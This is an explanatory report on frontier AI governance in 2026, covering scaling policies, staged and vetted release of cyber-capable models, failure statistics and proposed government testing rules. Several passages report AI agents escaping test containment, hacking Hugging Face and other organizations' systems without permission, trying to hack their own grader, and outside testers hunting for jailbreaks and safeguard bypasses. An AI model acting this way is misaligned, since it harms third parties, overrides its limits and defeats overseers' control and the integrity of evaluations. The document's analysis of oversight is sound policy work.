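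Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the stricter industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

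The policy still commits the company to delay in some circumstances involving "highly capable" models. For now, that means models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model, and no rival is close | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
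| All rivals with such models have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their safety, and delay as needed to do so |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Rivals are close and at least one has weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

The last row follows from what the policy omits, and it may well describe the usual situation. Amodei says leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

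Anthropic's reasoning is coherent, but it assumes more than the basic model of competition does. In the two-company game, a company that waits alone loses profit but still cuts the harm to outsiders from 10 to 5. For its pause to make the world less safe, Anthropic would have to be contributing something that a careless rival wouldn't, such as safety research that others use or influence over regulation. That may be true, but any developer can make the same claim. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise before competition had forced it to choose between that promise and keeping up with rivals.

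The new version did add other duties. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models, including internal models that do large-scale research autonomously. If a report covering a highly capable model leaves out important details, an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company must see the fuller version and comment publicly. These reports could help outsiders judge whether Anthropic should slow down, but they don't require it to.

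Not every change to a safety policy is a retreat. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six because frequent testing left its teams too little time to improve the tests. In 2025, it dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from the requirements of one security standard, reasoning that few employees could steal a model and that such theft would add little to the risks in question. Outsiders may find the first reason more convincing than the second, but they have no vote on the changes, which are proposed by Anthropic's chief executive and the official responsible for the policy and approved by its board. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the fourth update since the February rewrite, took effect on July 8.

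Voluntary frameworks can still have lasting effects. GovAI says they provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI now publishes a separate framework explaining how it meets its legal obligations in California and Europe.

### What happens inside the companies

Rules also depend on whether safety staff can stop a launch. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, using company documents, journalism and academic work. It looks for cases where ethics teams and procedures remain in place but have little influence on company decisions. For each company, it considers what oversight existed, how much authority it had, how strong the competition was, whether staff could delay or change a decision, and what happened.

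Frimpong finds that Google, which dismissed the prominent ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, spread responsibility across so many departments that nobody had much authority. He points to the departures of safety researchers and the 2023 leadership crisis at OpenAI. Meta's oversight often reacted to problems after deployment. He finds less visible conflict at Microsoft, which had well-established review procedures, but concludes that it faced the same pressures.

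The study can't establish that competition weakened oversight. Frimpong chose only companies that had both strong competitors and public controversies, so he couldn't compare them with companies that lacked either. He also worked alone from public sources and interviewed nobody. Newspapers often report a researcher's dismissal but may never learn of a warning that persuaded managers to delay a product. Even so, such cases show that companies can ignore their own ethics teams.

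In September 2026, a New York Times investigation, summarized by Basu, reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In the best-known attack, in July, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei writes that the agents also tried to hack the system that graded their work, but that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Deutscher reports that the model had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

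The harm in the OpenAI case happened during testing, so delaying a public launch would not have prevented it. Mascellino reports that Anthropic also disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and that Meta disclosed an incident of its own. A promise to test before release can therefore fail to cover dangers that arise during the testing itself. The company also has to decide whether its containment is good enough to begin the test, and outsiders usually learn about that decision only if something goes wrong.

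### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) thinks competition can also make companies safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice, benefits from it and leads others to copy it. His main example is hiring. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a certain practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In the two-company game, better recruits raise the payoff from holding back alone.

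One recent example fits this account. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "a great idea" and said "we will do the same", in a reply reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Less than three weeks later, the White House accord called for independent evaluation. But the Hugging Face attack had put all these companies under pressure, so Anthropic's example may not have been the main reason for what followed.

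Amodei acknowledges that the strategy has a drawback. A company has the most influence when it leads the field, but leading also speeds up everyone else. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and that its idea of good safety is still inadequate. He also disputes Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the short term, and sometimes doesn't.

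Hiring outside evaluators is also relatively easy for rivals to copy. A company has to spend some money and give up some secrecy, but it doesn't have to postpone a product. A rival that copies a long delay loses sales, and the recruits it gains may not make up for them.

### Can outsiders check?

Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He proposes embedded evaluators as the solution and compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks.

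Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the comparison between Anthropic's evaluators and bank supervisors because the government requires banks to accept supervisors and can impose large fines. He argues that if Anthropic's backers paid the evaluators as much as the company's engineers, the evaluators would have a reason to keep those backers happy, and if they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Karpf thinks the arrangement would look more like Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't take away.

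METR's work so far offers a partial answer. Anthropic let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff, and METR then reported that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that the researchers attributed much of the acceleration to AI itself. METR gave people worried about the pace important information from outside the company, but it had no power to slow the acceleration.

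### The delays of late 2026

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

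Anthropic took two other steps to slow itself. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also plans an experimental 14-day wait after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Before this, its best-known act of restraint was probably limiting the release of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview.

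A delay is costly only if it makes the company give up something it would otherwise have had, such as sales or part of its lead. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because rivals are so close behind. But if METR is right that development has doubled in speed, Anthropic could stop all work for six weeks and still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it did before, and it has stopped only the pretraining of one model. The announcement clearly didn't cause a panic among investors either. Anthropic had gone public on November 19, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. They may have risen for other reasons, and a single day's trading is weak evidence of the long-term cost.

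The pause on releases could cost more if it lasts, since customers might leave for a company with a newer model, though Anthropic can still sell its existing models. The 14-day wait is a smaller constraint, but it affects internal deployment, where outsiders have the least influence. If Anthropic finished a frontier model every three months, the wait would take up about 15% of the time between models. Research would slow by less than that, because staff could keep using the previous model.

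In September, Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Staying private could make it easier to delay models later, because the company would face less pressure from public shareholders. But delaying the listing doesn't itself delay any model, and Basu reports that OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors and announced products designed to work more independently on the day of the accord. Karpf criticizes Anthropic too, saying that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay its listing.

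Outsiders also need to know what the company would have done without the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replies that a fake pause would be so serious that an employee would probably expose it. That offers some protection, but it depends on an employee being willing to risk their career.

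Embedded evaluators could make such a delay much easier to verify. Before the delay began, Anthropic could show them the planned start date and the safety goals it had to meet before resuming. The evaluators could then check how the company used the computers it had set aside for pretraining, because using them to make another model more capable would undo part of the delay. They would need the right to publish their findings without the company's approval. Waiting would be hardest if a rival released a stronger model while Anthropic was still short of its goals. If Anthropic kept waiting, the sacrifice would be obvious, and it would be doing what it said in its February policy it couldn't promise to do alone.

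## How does staged release work, and what can each stage reveal?

In a staged release, a company starts by giving a model to some users, or by giving everyone limited use of it. It then widens access or permitted uses in steps, deciding at each step whether to continue or stop. Some users get the model sooner than they would if the company delayed the whole release, and staged release can expose problems that laboratory tests miss.

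### Six steps from staff to open weights

A developer can widen access to a frontier model in six steps, though companies often skip or merge some of them.

| Stage | Who gains access | What the company can learn | What should stop the next step | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff | Whether the model does real work and stays within its instructions | An agent breaks out of its test environment or deceives staff | Yes, but the work it did remains |
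| Outside testers | Government institutes, hired experts, bug hunters | Dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards | A bypass that unlocks a whole class of dangerous requests | Yes |
| Vetted customers | Approved organizations and people | How the model performs on real systems | Misuse by an approved user | Yes, by closing accounts |
| Paid access with limits | Paying customers, up to a cap on use | Demand, common misuse, harmless requests that the safeguards block | More abuse than the company can monitor | Yes, but customers lose a service they paid for |
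| General access | Anyone who accepts the terms | Rare failures and unexpected uses | Serious harm, or a bypass the company can't fix | Yes, with disruption for many people |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Flaws that researchers find by studying the model itself | Nothing, since this is the last step | No |

Outside testers are useful because they try to make the system fail. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, bug hunters spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model respond as if it had no safeguards. They found none, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. OpenAI gave the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, access to GPT-5.4-Cyber so they could evaluate its hacking abilities and safeguards.

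A bad safety test result can delay a launch. In August 2026, OpenAI postponed GPT-6 Astra because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in testing, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. The delay lasted about a month, according to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026).

Later stages teach a company little if it can't see what its users do. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. But some limits on access have nothing to do with safety. Anthropic at first included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks because it wasn't sure it had enough computing capacity.

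### Limiting what the system may do

Companies can also stage a release by gradually expanding what the system is allowed to do. A company that sells a bookkeeping agent could give the full agent to ten businesses and add more each month. Or it could let every customer use the agent to read invoices, then to draft payments for a person to approve, then to make payments of up to $50, and eventually up to $5,000.

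Limiting what an agent can do lets the company learn from a normal mix of customers from the start and caps the loss from any single mistake. But a year of reading invoices reveals little about how the agent will behave once it can move money. Small payments are better evidence of how it will handle large ones, unless criminals wait for the higher limit before they attack.

Anthropic combined both kinds of staging in June. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but an older model answered when filters detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. The filters also screened for attempts to train a competing model on Fable 5's answers. They were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A small group of security teams got Mythos 5, which lacked the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic admitted that Fable 5's filters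 caught harmless requests and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner. A biologist with an innocent question could therefore get a weaker answer from the older model.

### GPT-2 and the gradient of release

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019. That February it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. People could download each version, so OpenAI could hold back the next one but couldn't recall earlier ones. It also couldn't fully control the timing, because two researchers released their own replica of the full model in August.

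Irene Solaiman, who worked on that release at OpenAI, later turned the idea into a general framework. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based (through a programming interface), downloadable and fully open. Her levels describe how people access a system, while the six steps in the table also separate groups of users. She stresses that closing a system reduces some risks but concentrates power in the company that controls it. When Anthropic withheld a model in 2026, InfoQ (2026) reported that Reddit users recalled GPT-2 and debated whether the announcement was just hype or marketing.

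### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The company said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and that other developers would soon have similar models. It wanted the people who maintain important software to find and fix the flaws first, an effort it named Project Glasswing.

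Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Simon Willison, a programmer outside the project, thought restricting access to Claude Mythos was justified (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

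The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. By May 22, Glasswing's partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to an Anthropic update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026).

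Fixing the flaws was much slower than finding them. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and whose maintainers are often volunteers. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Experts, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

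The security expert Bruce Schneier found these results suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he objects that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust data it wouldn't release. He also denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic's May update had already offered reasons for the small number of patches: maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, Anthropic had probably missed some patches, and maintainers were overloaded. The Firefox fixes are evidence that Mythos was unusually good, and so is the British institute's finding that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. But outsiders couldn't check the total of 10,000, and Schneier is right that withholding the details made the project hard to judge.

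On June 2, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organizations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. For most of the new organizations, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also had access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

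On June 9, nine weeks after the restricted release began, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale as Fable 5 and said its safeguards were robust enough for general release. Only a week earlier, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had said that the company and its rivals "have yet to develop" the safeguards this required. The last tests may have finished during that week. Outsiders had helped test the safeguards, but Anthropic made the final decision.

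Three days after the launch, the government ordered the suspension described earlier. Amazon researchers had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same flaws. It also says that a new filter blocks the technique over 99% of the time but stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic couldn't tell in real time which users were foreign nationals, so even the security teams using Mythos 5 lost access. On June 26, the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again, five days before the public regained Fable 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". The episode shows that vetting has a practical advantage, because a company that knows who its users are can restore access to some of them first.

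Anthropic never sold Mythos Preview to the general public, and users of its successors still need to be vetted. On November 30, Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to verified US public-sector defenders through a government cloud service (Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026)). The public waited nine weeks for most of the model's capabilities, and after almost eight months still couldn't use its full hacking abilities.

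### Vetted access at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began by admitting far more people. A week after the Mythos announcement, it opened Trusted Access for Cyber, a program it had started in February 2026, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company preferred identity checks and published criteria, which it hoped to automate. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do toward verifying who uses them.

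OpenAI's approach was easier to justify because its cybersecurity models were versions of models it already sold. In May it offered three levels: ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialists such as authorized penetration testers. OpenAI trained the specialist version mainly to refuse less and didn't expect it to be much more capable (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). Giving it to more people therefore added less risk than giving them Mythos would have.

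The two companies' programs later became more alike. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) describes two tiers introduced in August: Daybreak Blue, for defensive work with its general models, and Daybreak Red, for its specialized cybersecurity models. In November, OpenAI released the stronger GPT-6 Cyber first to a small number of approved customers because of concern about cyberattacks, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. Anthropic replaced its invitation list with applications and began accepting individuals as well as organizations. Its *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, which limit who can use the models and what they can do with them.

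| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Analyzing malware, checking reported flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

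Every tier forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its own discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### How many tasks reveal a rare failure?

Suppose an agent deletes the wrong customer's records once in every 100,000 tasks. If each task is independent, the chance of seeing at least one such failure in n tasks is

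1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^n

| Tasks | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 26% |
| 300,000 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.99% |

If an agent loses a customer's records about once in every 100,000 tasks, a month-long trial with 100 vetted customers will probably not reveal the problem, because at ten tasks a day each they will complete only 30,000 tasks. The company may conclude that the agent is safe. If it then releases the agent to the public and people run a million tasks a day, about ten customers will lose their records every day.

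A clean record does set a limit on how common a failure can be. The usual way to calculate the limit is to find the failure rate, p, at which a run of n tasks would have only a 5% chance of going perfectly:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to p = 3/n, so statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30,000 tasks without a failure, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the true rate in this example. To say with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, it would need 300,000 tasks without a failure.

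The rule holds only if later tasks resemble earlier ones and someone notices every failure. If people notice only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. The rule also reveals little about the risk from attackers, who look for an input that makes a system fail and then use it repeatedly. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. If those runs had been independent samples of everything the program would face, the rule would have put the failure rate below one in a million, but an attacker who knew about the flaw could have triggered it deliberately.

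Companies can learn more from the same number of tasks by counting near misses. If an agent tries to delete the wrong records once in 1,000 tasks and a confirmation prompt usually stops it, 30,000 tasks will produce about 30 such attempts. Testers can also focus on tasks where failure seems most likely. But a company has to think of a danger before it can design a test or alarm for it, and wide release sometimes exposes failures that nobody imagined.

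### Where staging fails

Early users are usually a poor sample of later ones. Most of Glasswing's partners were large organizations with professional security teams. Anthropic's vetted users must also protect their accounts well, and the higher tiers require background checks. These users are less likely than the public to misuse a model or misunderstand its answers, so a few months without serious problems among them is weak evidence of how the public will use it. A company could improve the sample by adding a small random group of ordinary customers before general release, at least for products whose mistakes it can reverse.

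Rivals also limit how long a restriction helps. On June 2, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Defenders had to use their head start before then, and a serious flaw took an average of two weeks to patch once maintainers knew about it. Extending the restriction would have given maintainers more time, but attackers would eventually have had similar tools. A company that sees a rival catching up also has a commercial reason to cut a stage short.

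The company usually decides when a stage has gone well enough. Without a specific condition set in advance, a company under pressure can treat almost any result as good enough. In April, Anthropic made general release of models like Mythos depend on better safeguards, but its announcement didn't say how it would measure them. A company could instead commit to a measurable condition before each stage begins. For the bookkeeping agent, it might require 300,000 monitored payments without a serious error before raising the limit, and let an outside evaluator check the count. Regulators can make such conditions compulsory through government tests or permits like those for driverless cars.

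### Who gains from early access

Early access to a powerful model is valuable, and in cybersecurity the AI companies now decide who gets it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that selective access lets AI companies earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone. Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out. Anthropic also got good publicity, though Schneier thinks the press coverage was too uncritical.

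The launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products and could start using the model months before uninvited competitors. Some of the benefit spread further, since everyone who uses Firefox gets Mozilla's fixes without needing access to Mythos. Privileged access is therefore easier to defend for organizations that maintain widely used software than for those that mainly want a better product to sell. Anthropic's current rules make a similar distinction by letting an approved security firm use the models on its own systems but requiring separate permission for each service or product it offers to clients. The permission requirement makes misuse harder, but it gives Anthropic influence over which security products reach the market.

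Open-source maintainers gained the least compared with the work they took on. Anthropic gave open-source security organizations $4 million, compared with the $100 million in credits it offered for using the model. By May, the project had too few people to check and fix flaws, and finding them was no longer the difficult part.

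## Should a model have to pass a government test before release?

If a model had to pass a government test before release, its developer would no longer decide alone whether to release it. As of September 17, 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring such a test. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. The government tests models by agreement with developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each proposed ways to make testing compulsory.

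### The parts of a testing rule

A testing rule has to specify what triggers the test, who runs it, what access the testers get, how long they have, what counts as failure, and whether anyone can block the release after a failure. Even if the test is mandatory, a company may still control its launch date if the testers can't block the release or have too little time to finish.

CAISI, the Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models, relies on agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024 and have since renegotiated them. In June, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting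 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to design another voluntary scheme. The White House completed the scheme in August but did not publish it.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated June 2, proposes a mandatory CAISI evaluation. Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which includes options for blocking dangerous models. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, both members of Congress, relies mainly on private auditors.

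Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

| Arrangement | Trigger | Tester | Access | Time | What counts as failure | Power to block |
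|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Developer agrees | CAISI, with other agencies | Unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | No public limit | No public pass mark | None |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Hacking ability above a classified level, if the developer volunteers | Federal agencies | The model, under confidentiality and security rules | Up to 30 days | Not defined | None |
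| White House framework, August 2026, as reported | Closed, state-of-the-art model that poses a national security risk, if the developer volunteers | Officials from several agencies | A nearly finished model in a secure environment | Up to 30 days | Not public | None reported |
| OpenAI proposal | Public release of one of the most capable models | CAISI | The model and its safeguards | A legal deadline, after which the company may release anyway | No pass mark; CAISI recommends fixes | None |
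| Anthropic proposal | Developer's size and training compute | Independent evaluator, possibly a government agency later | The most capable models and unredacted risk reports | Enough for a sound evaluation | Significant risk of catastrophe, or an inadequate evaluation | Yes, as an option |
| Great American AI Act draft | Developer's size and training compute | Licensed private auditor | Unredacted documents and other necessary information | First audit within a year, then every six months | Catastrophic risks that outweigh the model's benefits | No direct veto; courts can order compliance |
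| EU AI Act | General-purpose model on the EU market | European Commission | The model, and source code if necessary | No fixed period before release | Breach of the Act or serious systemic risk | Can restrict access to the EU market |

None of these arrangements makes every frontier model pass a government test before release. The EU comes closest to a binding veto, but a company doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

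### What the June order asks for

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register printed it three days later. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposal with the same title, dates the order June 1. More importantly, press reports generally describe the 30-day review as coming before a model's public release, but under the order, the 30 days run back from the day developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". These partners could include companies that run power grids or other critical infrastructure.

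Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners nine weeks before it put a model of the same class on general sale. On a similar schedule, the order's wording would let officials start testing about 13 weeks before the public launch. If the 30 days came just before the public launch instead, testing would start about two months later, when dozens of organizations would already have the model.

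Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer officials three days and still take part. The order covers only cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would therefore fall outside the scheme if it was bad at hacking. The order also states that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license or permit for new models.

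The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. But the suspension of Fable 5, ten days after Trump signed the order, had already shown that the government can penalize a company without a testing law. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then worked closely with the government before launching GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model. Both companies may have cooperated anyway, but a voluntary review looks more attractive to a company that has just seen a rival's product suspended.

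### Secret rules and smaller developers

On August 3, a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete but would not disclose its contents. The order had classified the hacking benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework itself. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft.

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but that neither term is clearly defined. Officials want nearly finished models rather than early versions. Open-weight models appear to be exempt, even though Chinese open-weight models are among those that worry Washington most.

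Smaller and open-source developers worry that the framework could push customers toward closed models that appear to have government approval. Companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model. Being excluded could also help smaller and open-source developers, since they would face fewer obstacles while catching up with the leaders. Which effect is larger depends on whether customers treat a government review as a mark of quality.

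Some secrecy is justified because publishing the exact hacking tests could help attackers or let companies train their models to pass. But officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish who reviews a model, how long they take and how a company can appeal. Large developers can ask the officials they already meet whether their next model will need a 30-day review, while a small developer may have to plan its funding and launch without knowing. Outsiders also can't see whether officials treat similar models alike, or why they choose some "trusted partners" for early access over others.

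People with very different views of regulation have criticized the arrangement. Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Nolan reports that Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee AI in public view.

### What happens after a bad result?

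OpenAI and Anthropic disagree most about whether the government should be able to block a model's release. OpenAI wants CAISI to evaluate a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but "not to approve or block deployments". Under its proposal, the developer would publish the findings and its response. Federal agencies would refuse to use frontier systems that had not undergone a recognized evaluation, so a company that skipped the test could lose government customers.

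Khan argues that without a veto over releases, CAISI would be a well-funded team of testers rather than a gatekeeper. Publishing a warning might embarrass a company into waiting, and the threat of lawsuits would remain, but neither would undo a catastrophe after an unsafe launch. Khan also acknowledges a good reason to deny CAISI a veto, since a single government official could abuse it to keep a product off the market.

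OpenAI would phase in the compulsory evaluation only when CAISI had enough experts and equipment. Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation, and a company could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed it. If CAISI can run two four-week evaluations at a time, it can finish 26 a year. If five developers each submit six new models or major updates a year, at least four of the 30 will go out without a finished evaluation. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. That would help with a temporary rush, but if submissions stayed at 30 a year, the backlog would keep growing until CAISI hired more people.

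Anthropic describes several ways to give an agency power over unsafe models. The agency could act if a developer failed to publish required reports, used an evaluator who was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, gave the evaluator too little time or access, or deployed models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. It could fine the developer, bar it from deploying more models until the developer fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. The covered risks are biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make these dangers worse.

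To prevent abuse, Anthropic suggests making the agency go to court, or letting it act only on specified violations and not on its own assessment of risk. Under the second option, the agency might have no grounds to intervene if a qualified private evaluator had enough time and access but wrongly concluded that a model was safe. Anthropic therefore proposes that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones in important cases, so that companies can't shop for a lenient one.

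In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that the government should block or reverse a model's release if it doesn't meet high safety standards. This is stricter than the framework, which requires developers to engage an evaluator "regularly" and publish a risk report at least every six months, but doesn't require a new outside evaluation before each launch. A developer could release a model in February and not publish an outside review until summer. The agency would then be recalling the model rather than deciding whether to allow its release.

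On June 4, sponsors of the Great American AI Act released a draft for comment (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would also leave the launch decision with the company. Developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model before or at release. Licensed auditors would check large developers every six months, and CAISI could order extra audits after a serious incident or a major change to a model (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

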